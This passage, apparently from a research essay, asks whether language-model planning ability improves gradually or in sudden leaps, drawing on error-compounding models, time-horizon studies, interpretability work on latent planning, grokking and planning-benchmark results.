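The missing-ingredient argument relies on the same multiplication, but across different abilities instead of repeated steps. In the earlier example, one weak ability out of four kept the overall score low. Moderate weakness in every ability can lower the score just as much. Suppose that planning needs six abilities. A model with five abilities at 95% and one at 5% scores 4% on a test of complete plans, while a model with all six at 60% scores 5%, so the test barely distinguishes them.

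Raising the first model's weak ability to 95% increases its score from 4% to 74%, but raising one of the second model's abilities to 95% increases its score only from 5% to 7%. To make a large gain, the second model's developers would have to improve all six abilities. If all six rose together from 60% to 70%, 80% and then 90%, the score would also rise steeply, from 5% to 12%, 26% and then 53%, without any single ability causing the rise.

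So a low score is not evidence for or against a missing ingredient, and neither is a steep rise by itself. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by doing one part of the work perfectly for the model. The score of the model with a single weakness would jump to 77% if the help covered that weakness and would barely change otherwise. The score of the model that is mediocre at everything would rise from 5% to 8% whichever part they did.

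The product model assumes that abilities measured separately stay as reliable when a model uses them together. Sinha and colleagues tested this by splitting up their running-total task. Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they kept a running total of numbers the researchers supplied, their accuracy fell slightly over time. It fell much more when they also had to look up each number. The models had every ability on the list, but they struggled to keep track of the total while doing something else, so they did much worse than their separate scores would have predicted.

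### Following a plan without slipping

The running-total task involves no planning, but bigger models still did better at it. Sinha and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion. Beyond the smallest models, size made almost no difference on a single step, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. The gains did not seem to shrink with size, although the researchers thought four sizes were too few to fit a scaling law.

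The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task, but in this experiment accuracy fell as the task went on. This could be because longer conversations are harder to process, or because the models do worse after seeing their own wrong answers. To test these explanations separately, the researchers edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

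Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, but this effect shrank with scale and almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, and scale did not fix this. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it occurs because a network trained to continue text in the most likely way will predict another wrong answer after many wrong ones.

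Self-conditioning violates the independence assumption, but it can't shorten the plans a model completes when one mistake means failure, because the model has already failed by the time an error appears in its history. On such a test, only the fall in accuracy with an error-free history matters. Self-conditioning does harm when mistakes can be repaired, because an agent has to recover just when it has become more likely to make another mistake. Recovery therefore helps less than the formula *e*(1 − *r*) predicts. Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures on more realistic tests and judged that a similar pattern accounted for about 20% of failures on general assistant tasks, 33% on online shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks.

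Reasoning models did not become less accurate after making mistakes. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their previous answers were wrong as when all were right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to give the correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation, which may help them approach each turn afresh. Telling models to check their previous answers had mixed results.

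Reasoning had an even larger effect on how many steps a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not do four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, did more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet, the second-best model, reached 432 steps, about a fifth as many as GPT-5. If the steps were independent, the test's required 80% success rate would correspond to about 99.99% accuracy per step for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude. A difference too small to notice on a short test would then produce a fivefold difference in the number of steps. The jump from V3 to R1 is harder to explain by a small gain in accuracy per step, because R1 writes out intermediate totals, which is a different way of doing the sum.

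Other experiments have found even sharper failures. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave models repetitive tasks such as replacing letters according to a rule and adding whole numbers. If a model applied the same procedure at each position with a constant error rate, accuracy would follow *p*ⁿ. Instead it stayed high and then collapsed around a characteristic length, which they call an accuracy cliff. Their formula for the chance of getting all *N* items right is:

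exp(−β₀ × *N* × α^(*N* − 1))

Here β₀ is the basic error rate, and α describes how fast errors accumulate. If α is 1, the result is ordinary exponential decay. If it is slightly larger, the error rate grows with length.

This kind of accumulation makes much sharper jumps possible. On a task with 1,000 items and a basic error rate of one in 100,000, lowering α from 1.005 to 1.0025 raises success from 23% to 89%. If errors were independent, halving the error rate would add at most about 25 percentage points. A modest improvement in a model's ability to stay on track could therefore look like a leap, even if its accuracy on a single item stayed the same.

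It is less clear which ability fails first over a long run. Sinha and colleagues found that the weak point was keeping track of a running value. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to keep a counter, process each new item and recognise items they had already seen. In the ordinary version, the counter never failed, but errors in recognising repeats rose as the run went on. When the experimenter put a block of irrelevant text before each step, the counter failed in every trial. The bottleneck seems to depend on the task and on what else is in the context, which makes it harder to identify a single missing ability that generally limits long plans.

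### Do agents have a half-life?

Most real tasks do not divide neatly into steps, so researchers often measure length by how long a skilled person would take. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in this way, that it completes half the time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% time horizon, *T*₅₀, is then the agent's half-life, and its success rate on a task of length *t* is:

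*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *T*₅₀)

This is *p*ⁿ with *n* counting minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord calculates that if the 50% horizon doubles every seven months, the 99% horizon will reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. An agent could therefore pass a test of day-long tasks years before it is reliable enough to be trusted with them.

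Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's more complicated one. He took that as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

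The model soon ran into trouble. Kwa and colleagues reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where Ord's formula predicts a factor of about three. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis after seeing an analysis that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t* ÷ λ)^*k*)

In this formula, λ sets the timescale. The hazard, or the chance of failing in the next minute, stays constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people was 0.37. Newer models had longer horizons because λ had improved, while *k* had changed little.

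This matters most for high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while a *k* of 0.6 implies about half a minute. These figures are very uncertain, because Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons 20 times longer.

A falling hazard could mean that agents settle into a task or get better at repairing their mistakes, but it could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord mentioned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 minutes. The hazard within each task is constant. Average success is 56% on 20-minute tasks and 41% on 40-minute ones, whereas a single constant hazard across all tasks would give 31% (56% squared) at 40 minutes. The average falls more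 slowly because the agent's successes on longer tasks come mostly from the easy kind.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these explanations can't be told apart from the curve of success against task length. Running the same task more than once can separate them. When the hazard is constant, the chance of completing a task twice in a row equals the chance of completing one task of the same kind that is twice as long. In the example above, the agent completes a 20-minute task twice in a row 41% of the time, the same as its success rate on 40-minute tasks. If the hazard fell during a task, the agent would complete the longer task more often than it completed two shorter runs in a row, and if the hazard rose, it would do so less often.

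In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which repeated runs gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. In an earlier release of the data, the runs suggested a rising hazard for the five leading models. In a later release, they suggested a rising hazard for three of the five leading models whose runs Zhao could compare across batches. When Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on, the evidence of a rising hazard disappeared for all ten leading models in that release.

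The work is a recent preprint by a single author, who reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation. It also depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. A rising value may only mean that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. For now, it seems unwise to infer from time horizons either that agents recover well during long tasks or that they steadily get worse. Experiments that lengthen the same task, like those by Sinha and colleagues, are better evidence.

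### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

The best-known dispute about sudden jumps in language models began with Wei and colleagues in 2022. They collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance, while models above a certain size did much better. They called the abilities behind these jumps emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding among them. If abilities really appeared this suddenly, nobody could predict the next one by extrapolating from smaller models.

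In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the apparent jumps might come from how the tests were scored. Many tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit sum right 50% of the time gets the whole sum right about 3% of the time, and raising its accuracy to 90% per digit raises that to about 59%. When they used scores that gave partial credit or measured the probability of each token, the curves became smooth and predictable. This is the same *p*ⁿ argument, applied to the parts of an answer instead of the steps of a plan.

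*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) shows the same problem in practice. It plots the scores of 19 models on a multi-step reasoning test against the computing power used to train them. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, then rose suddenly. The paper then uses the smaller models to predict how well the larger ones would do on each step. The predictions worked for every intermediate step and failed only for the last, which in one part of the test was a simple division. The paper suggests that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps, since models do not suddenly learn to divide at that scale.

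One reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter. A 200-step plan may be worthless to a customer if a single action is illegal. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly on a finer one. For planning, the answer depends on which kind of leap someone means. A pass-or-fail score can show a leap in practical effect, but it can't show that the model has started to plan differently.

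The stronger reply is that some thresholds remain when the scoring changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a network predicts text, and found abilities that appear only once the loss falls below a tipping point, even with continuous scores. This is a problem for the claim that scoring explains everything. But a tipping point can be where performance starts to climb, perhaps slowly, after staying at chance for a long time. Extrapolating from earlier results would then fail, as Wei and colleagues feared, though progress past the tipping point could still be gradual.

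*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that the chance of learning a skill can rise continuously with scale even though an individual network either learns it or doesn't. In the paper's experiments, changing only the random numbers used to set up the models could change whether performance on the same task improved steadily with size or jumped. If small, medium and large networks have a 10%, 40% and 80% chance of learning a skill, a developer who trains one of each may well see the first two fail and the third succeed. The average over many runs would rise smoothly.

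Training many copies of a very large model costs too much, so the evidence comes from toy models and from language models that the researchers partly reset and retrained. How often this happens in frontier models is therefore uncertain. Where it does, finer scoring would not remove the jump, because the network that learned the skill really would differ from the one before it.

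## Do new planning procedures appear inside networks as they grow?

The parcel company's second upgrade changed how the network planned and barely moved its score. Researchers can find a change like that only by looking at the activations, the numbers a network computes on the way from its input to its next token. They have mostly looked for latent planning, which takes place in the activations and never appears in the text. (Planning in a written chain of thought is easier to study, because anyone can read it.)

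### Decoding a word is not finding a plan

Researchers often look for planning with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a model's later output from its present activations. A probe can predict a word several tokens before the model writes it even if the model has not already chosen that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe would do just as well on a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no planning.

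They also tested a more realistic case. Models read the first sentence of a children's story and had to add a sentence that introduced an animal. In some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activations at the end of the prompt. The researchers then copied those activations from one prompt into another (activation patching). If the activations had determined the animal, the model should have switched to the animal from the source prompt. It did so less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The sentences also showed little sign of preparation for a particular animal. For example, one model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would suit a kitten equally well.

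Hanna and Ameisen call something latent planning only if it has two causal effects. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later, after at least one other token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that the word fits. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, but it doesn't need that representation to predict that the next word is "is". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which suppressing the representation must change at least one of the words in between.

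### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's main test requires only very simple planning. For example, a model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and should continue with "an accountant", so it needs some idea of the noun before it writes the article. The test has 353 nouns that take "a" and 105 that take "an". The researchers scored the two groups separately because a model that always writes "a" would choose the right article 77% of the time.

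They compared five sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open models. All five nearly always wrote "a" where it was correct. They differed on the nouns that take "an":

| Parameters | How often the model wrote "an" when it should | Active features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Very few |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often in the larger model | Many when the model was right, far fewer when it was wrong |
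| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Many in both cases |

The smallest models sometimes failed even when they could work out the answer. A second test began, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the model had to write "is" before "1". Small models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", getting the subtraction right but the verb wrong. The 4-billion-parameter model chose "is" slightly less often than chance, while the 8-billion-parameter model always chose it.

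The features in the table come from transcoders, networks that translate part of a model's activity into many features. Only a few are active at any moment, and ideally each represents one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the model wrote the article "an", and it strengthened other features that made "an" more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether these planning features mattered by changing them. When they set the features to zero in cases a model had got right, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in cases a model had got wrong, that probability rose sharply, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Zeroing or multiplying the planning features had little effect for nouns that take "a", presumably because "a" is the default and needs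 no plan.

The "accountant" feature might instead raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To check this, the researchers repeated the test while holding all the model's other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, which suggests that the plan worked mainly through intermediate features, as backward planning requires.

Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, where models had to choose between "el" and "la", even the best model correctly chose "la" less than 60% of the time, and few planning features were active. Chinese nouns take different measure words, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When the researchers replaced one sentence's planning features with another's, the measure word changed as expected in about 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models.

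### What half-formed features imply

The improvement from 8 to 14 billion parameters looks more like an existing planning procedure becoming reliable than a new one appearing. The 8-billion-parameter model already had features for the planned noun, and these led to the right article when they were strong enough. Its main problem seems to have been that it did not activate them reliably. Someone who tested only the models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters might have concluded that planning appeared suddenly, because the smaller model never used "an" where it was correct and the larger one nearly always did.

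These features could also give early warning of a new ability. A researcher who found them in the 4-billion-parameter model would have had good reason to expect larger models to succeed. However, it is much easier to know which features to look for in a choice between two articles than in an ability nobody has seen yet.

The study doesn't rule out a jump at a smaller size. Planning features are rare at 1.7 billion parameters and common at 4 billion, and there is no model in between, so the study can't show how they developed. Size may not be the only cause. Versions of the models without instruction training did slightly better on "a" and "an" but much worse on "is" and "are", which Hanna and Ameisen attribute to differences in training data.

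### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed them, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the whole phrase changed to suit the new ending. When they inserted a feature for "green", the line ended in "green", although it didn't rhyme.

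This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, over several words. However, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) notes that the finding rests on a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Anthropic also acknowledges that its method reveals only part of what happens in the model.

Open models gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced its rhyme features with those for another sound, it switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it planned forward. To test backward planning, they removed the last word from each altered line. What remained did not lead the model to the new rhyme more often than the original line did. The model seems to write most of the line without regard to the rhyme, detect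 that the end is near, then retrieve the sound it needs from the earlier text. In a few couplets, it also prepared short phrases such as "in the night".

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They had the models write rhyming couplets and shifted the activations at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme. When the first line ended in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After a shift towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then gave the model only the second line, without its last word, and asked it to finish the line. Every model completed ordinary lines with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under the shift were generally completed with the new rhyme about as often. The effects were stronger in larger models.

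Both studies included Qwen-3 models, so they can't both be right about strong backward planning. A weak effect would fit both sets of results, because the studies tested different things. Maar and colleagues tested whether lines favoured their rhyme at all, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether altered lines favoured the new rhyme more than the original lines did.

There is also a question about what a shift at the last word shows. It may alter the model's record of which sound to match, much as changing the word in the prompt would. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tried to separate this from a plan that the model forms before it starts the second line. They patched activations either at the last word or at the line break that follows it, and counted how often the model switched to the other rhyme:

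| Model | Switched after a change at the last word | Switched after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen-3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Within the Gemma-3 family, the change looks like a leap in procedure. The three smaller models drew on the last word of the first line while writing the second. The largest copied the rhyme to the line break and used it from there, with five attention heads (parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to draw information from) doing most of the copying. Probe results alone would have suggested a steadier change. A probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in smaller Gemma models too, although they did not use it there, and its advantage at that position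 over the next one grew from 11 points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

Size alone doesn't explain the change, because a Llama model more than twice as large didn't show it. Maar and colleagues also found a similar mechanism in Gemma-2, an older model with only 9 billion parameters. Ma and Rui used just five pairs of prompts. It also isn't clear that the new procedure helps, since models that keep attending to the last word can rhyme too.

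### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Planning in chess requires a player to consider the opponent's reply. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. They switched the search off, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass. It still played at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

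The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could replace one square's activations at a time with those from a slightly altered position.

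Across the puzzles, patching the square where the third move would land greatly reduced the network's preference for the correct first move. The average effect in the tenth layer would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched every other square except the one they had altered and the first move's destination. Even the most important of these had, on average, less than a third of the effect, measured in log odds.

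One attention head often carried information from the destination of the third move back to the destination of the first. Setting that one connection out of about 1.5 million to zero could lower the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues tested Leela on puzzles where it was likely to look ahead, and they don't claim that it does so in every position. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the other puzzles. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela's learned priors, its general preferences about which moves tend to be good, can override its look-ahead.

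In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans in the activations of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Altering these plans changed the network's moves. Its designers had not built in a search procedure or a model of how moves change the board, yet its planning resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal at the same time. The plans emerged during training at the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computing time before a move. This links a new procedure to a new ability, but the two could have developed together gradually.

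Leela's network has about 109 million parameters, fewer than any of the Qwen-3 models. So a small network can learn to look several moves ahead if its training rewards it for doing so. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that predicting text gives a weaker incentive to look ahead. During pre-training, the model sees the correct earlier words whatever it predicted. A model that expected "a" still sees "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so training penalizes it only slightly for not looking ahead.

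### Skills that arrive all at once

Small networks provide clearer evidence of abrupt change, because researchers can follow their entire training. Power and colleagues described a famous case, called grokking, in 2022. A network learning sums on a 12-hour clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, may soon memorise the answers to every sum in its training data but do badly on sums it hasn't seen. Much later, with no new data, it starts to get the unseen sums right as well. The training score doesn't show this change because it was already perfect.

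Even this change can happen gradually inside a network. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had grokked this kind of addition. They found that the general method had developed throughout the apparent plateau, alongside the memorised answers. The network's score on unseen sums rose sharply only as it lost the memorised answers. The right measurement could have tracked the method's development before that rise.

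Grokking also depends on the size of the network and on luck. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) explains grokking as a race between memorising and generalising, whose speeds change with model size. The researchers trained each size of network ten times, from different random starting numbers, on arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, as a clock does at 12. With larger primes, fewer model sizes grokked consistently. For three of the largest primes, no size they tried showed the delay in all ten runs.

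Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for similar jumps in ordinary language models. They studied Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training, using ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten runs did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied between runs. In individual runs, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

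The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns. One head learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token it should copy, and the task required both. The researchers then took the version of the model saved just before the leap and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns they would have just after it. That alone recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the network was already in place, so the leap came when the last missing part was added, although that part was only a set of attention patterns for copying.

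### How averages hide jumps

Suppose ten networks each jump from 0% to 100% on a skill, the first after 10,000 training steps, the second after 20,000, and so on. Their average score rises ten points every 10,000 steps, which looks like gradual learning even though each network learned the skill all at once.

Averaging over networks can also hide a jump in performance as size increases. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on longer ones, using 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, one that handled longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average rose much more smoothly. The two groups also appeared on a continuous measure of error.

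Some of the change was sudden even across random seeds. Single-layer networks never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, but some three-layer networks did. So there was a minimum size for learning the skill, and a larger size at which most networks learned it. A developer who trains one network at each size will probably notice only the larger size and mistake it for the minimum.

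An average over skills can hide jumps too. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small network on a puzzle with 16 outputs, each depending on three of 16 inputs. The network tended to learn one output at a time, each in a sudden step, and the order changed with the random seed. With thousands of such skills instead of 16, the average would look like a smooth curve. This may be why a language model's overall error can fall smoothly with scale while individual abilities appear abruptly.

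### From small networks to large ones

Grokking in particular may not carry over well to large language models. It usually occurs in networks that see the same examples many times, whereas large language models see most of their data about once, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out. Developers also test these models on tasks quite unlike next-token prediction, so there is no simple gap between training and test scores to track. Researchers are looking for looser equivalents. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to look for delayed generalisation during ordinary pre-training.

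Random seeds may matter more for large models than the Pythia results suggest. All the larger Pythia models learned to continue a repeated sequence, so chance stops mattering once a model is big enough for a skill. But frontier models attempt much harder tasks, and on some of these, one training run may succeed and another fail, as happened with the smallest Pythia models. If a new frontier model planned far better than its predecessor, its developers would have trouble telling whether its size had made that likely or they had been lucky, because they would have only one run to go on.

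Whether planning could improve in a broad leap depends mostly on whether different kinds of planning share the same mechanisms. So far they seem not to. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing grammatical articles and completing couplets, and think that models acquire planning piecemeal, starting with whatever is common and useful in the training text. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carried rhymes in one model contributed little when it answered questions. If larger models also plan with a collection of separate mechanisms, each could appear abruptly while planning as a whole improved steadily. Yudkowsky expects a compact core, which would have to serve many kinds of planning at once. Researchers have not found one in these models, though they have tested only short plans in fairly small ones.

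## Did performance on planning puzzles climb or jump?

Scores on planning puzzles suggest that performance jumped when reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and has climbed fairly steadily since. The size of the jump depends heavily on which puzzles and models are compared. These puzzles need much longer plans than a rhyming couplet does, and researchers can give them to the largest commercial models even though outsiders can't inspect those models' activations.

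### When language models could not plan

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues at Arizona State University created *PlanBench* and spent two years retesting new models on it. Their main test was 600 puzzles from Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. The puzzles have 3 to 5 blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600, taking about a quarter of a second on each.

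The researchers also used Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same puzzles but replaces the names of actions and relations with unrelated words. The change makes no difference to a classical planner. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported scores for many language models, with and without a worked example in the prompt. This table gives the better of the two for some of them:

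| Model | Released | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 35% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 59% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 36% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 58% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | July 2024 | 63% | 4% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 57% | 19% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 98% | 53% |

Before o1, newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and scored about the same on the ordinary puzzles. Some models did far worse than any in the table. Gemini 1 Pro, for example, solved at most 11%.

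The group's explanation was that language models retrieve something close to plans they have seen, rather than working out what each action does. A model that reasoned from the rules should have coped with new words. But GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised puzzles, even when the prompt included a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the group tested it within about a week. They also made a new set of obfuscated tasks, with random strings for names, in case the disguised puzzles had leaked into the model's training data. o1-preview solved 37% of the new tasks, while earlier models had solved none. The group's fuller study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), found the same pattern in delivery puzzles.

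The new ability had clear limits. On 110 larger Blocksworld puzzles, which had 6 to 20 blocks and took at least 20 steps to solve, o1-preview solved only 24%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. Running o1-preview on a hundred of the small puzzles cost $42, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o.

By AI Impacts' method, the jump on ordinary Blocksworld looks modest. The best score rose by 28 points in the 16 months from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1, and o1-preview added another 35 points two months later, which put it about a year and a half ahead of the earlier trend. But scores have less room to rise as they approach 100%, so the error rate may be a better measure. If errors are independent and any error ruins the plan, the error rate per step slightly more than halved between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, then fell by a factor of about 20 with o1-preview. By that measure, o1-preview was about five years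 ahead of trend. On Mystery Blocksworld, the best score had not improved since GPT-4, so the method gives no finite size for the discontinuity.

These figures are rough because each trend rests on two models from different companies. Even so, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the whole jump, because the implied accuracy per step also improved a lot.

o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model, did slightly worse than Llama 3.1 on ordinary Blocksworld and about five times as well on the disguised version. So reasoning training seems to have helped most where the model could not rely on familiar words.

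### 360 new puzzles

PlanBench's main set was too easy to separate the models that followed o1. Corrêa and colleagues used much harder puzzles from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planners. The tasks are stacking blocks (Blocksworld), making sandwiches for children with allergies, running a lift, painting floor tiles, directing planetary rovers, delivering packages, collecting spanners to tighten nuts (Spanner), and solving Sokoban puzzles. They generated 45 new tasks for each domain, so no model could have memorised the solutions. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some tasks need plans of more than 1,000 steps.

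Each model got the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a standard program checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The researchers then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string. In order of first release, the language models scored as follows out of 360:

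| Model | First released | Reasoning model? | Standard tasks | Obfuscated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version) | 2022 | No | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Yes | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Yes | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Yes | 245 | 231 |

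The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 tasks of each kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead on standard tasks comes from only two domains, sandwiches and spanners, which involve a lot of repetition. Gemini solved 89 of the 90 tasks in those domains, compared with 53 for Scorpion Maidu. Scorpion Maidu led across the other six domains, 181 to 156. The gap was widest for rovers, where Gemini solved 16 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

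The models could produce very long plans, such as GPT-5's valid 1,729-step plan for a lift puzzle. But a long plan isn't necessarily hard to find when any valid plan counts. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This always works and requires little foresight, though the model still has to keep track of hundreds of blocks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its score when the names became random strings, while R1 lost 41% and GPT-5 lost 26%. Recognising the puzzles doesn't seem to explain this result, though memory may have helped somewhat. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban, Floortile (the tile-painting puzzle) and Transport (the delivery puzzle) from their structure alone, and never recognised the other four domains. Its net loss was seven tasks in each group.

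Each model attempted each task only once, so differences of a few tasks mean little. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random names than with ordinary ones.

The classical planners also use far fewer computing resources. They run on one processor core and typically take seconds, while R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy.

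### Was GPT-5 a leap?

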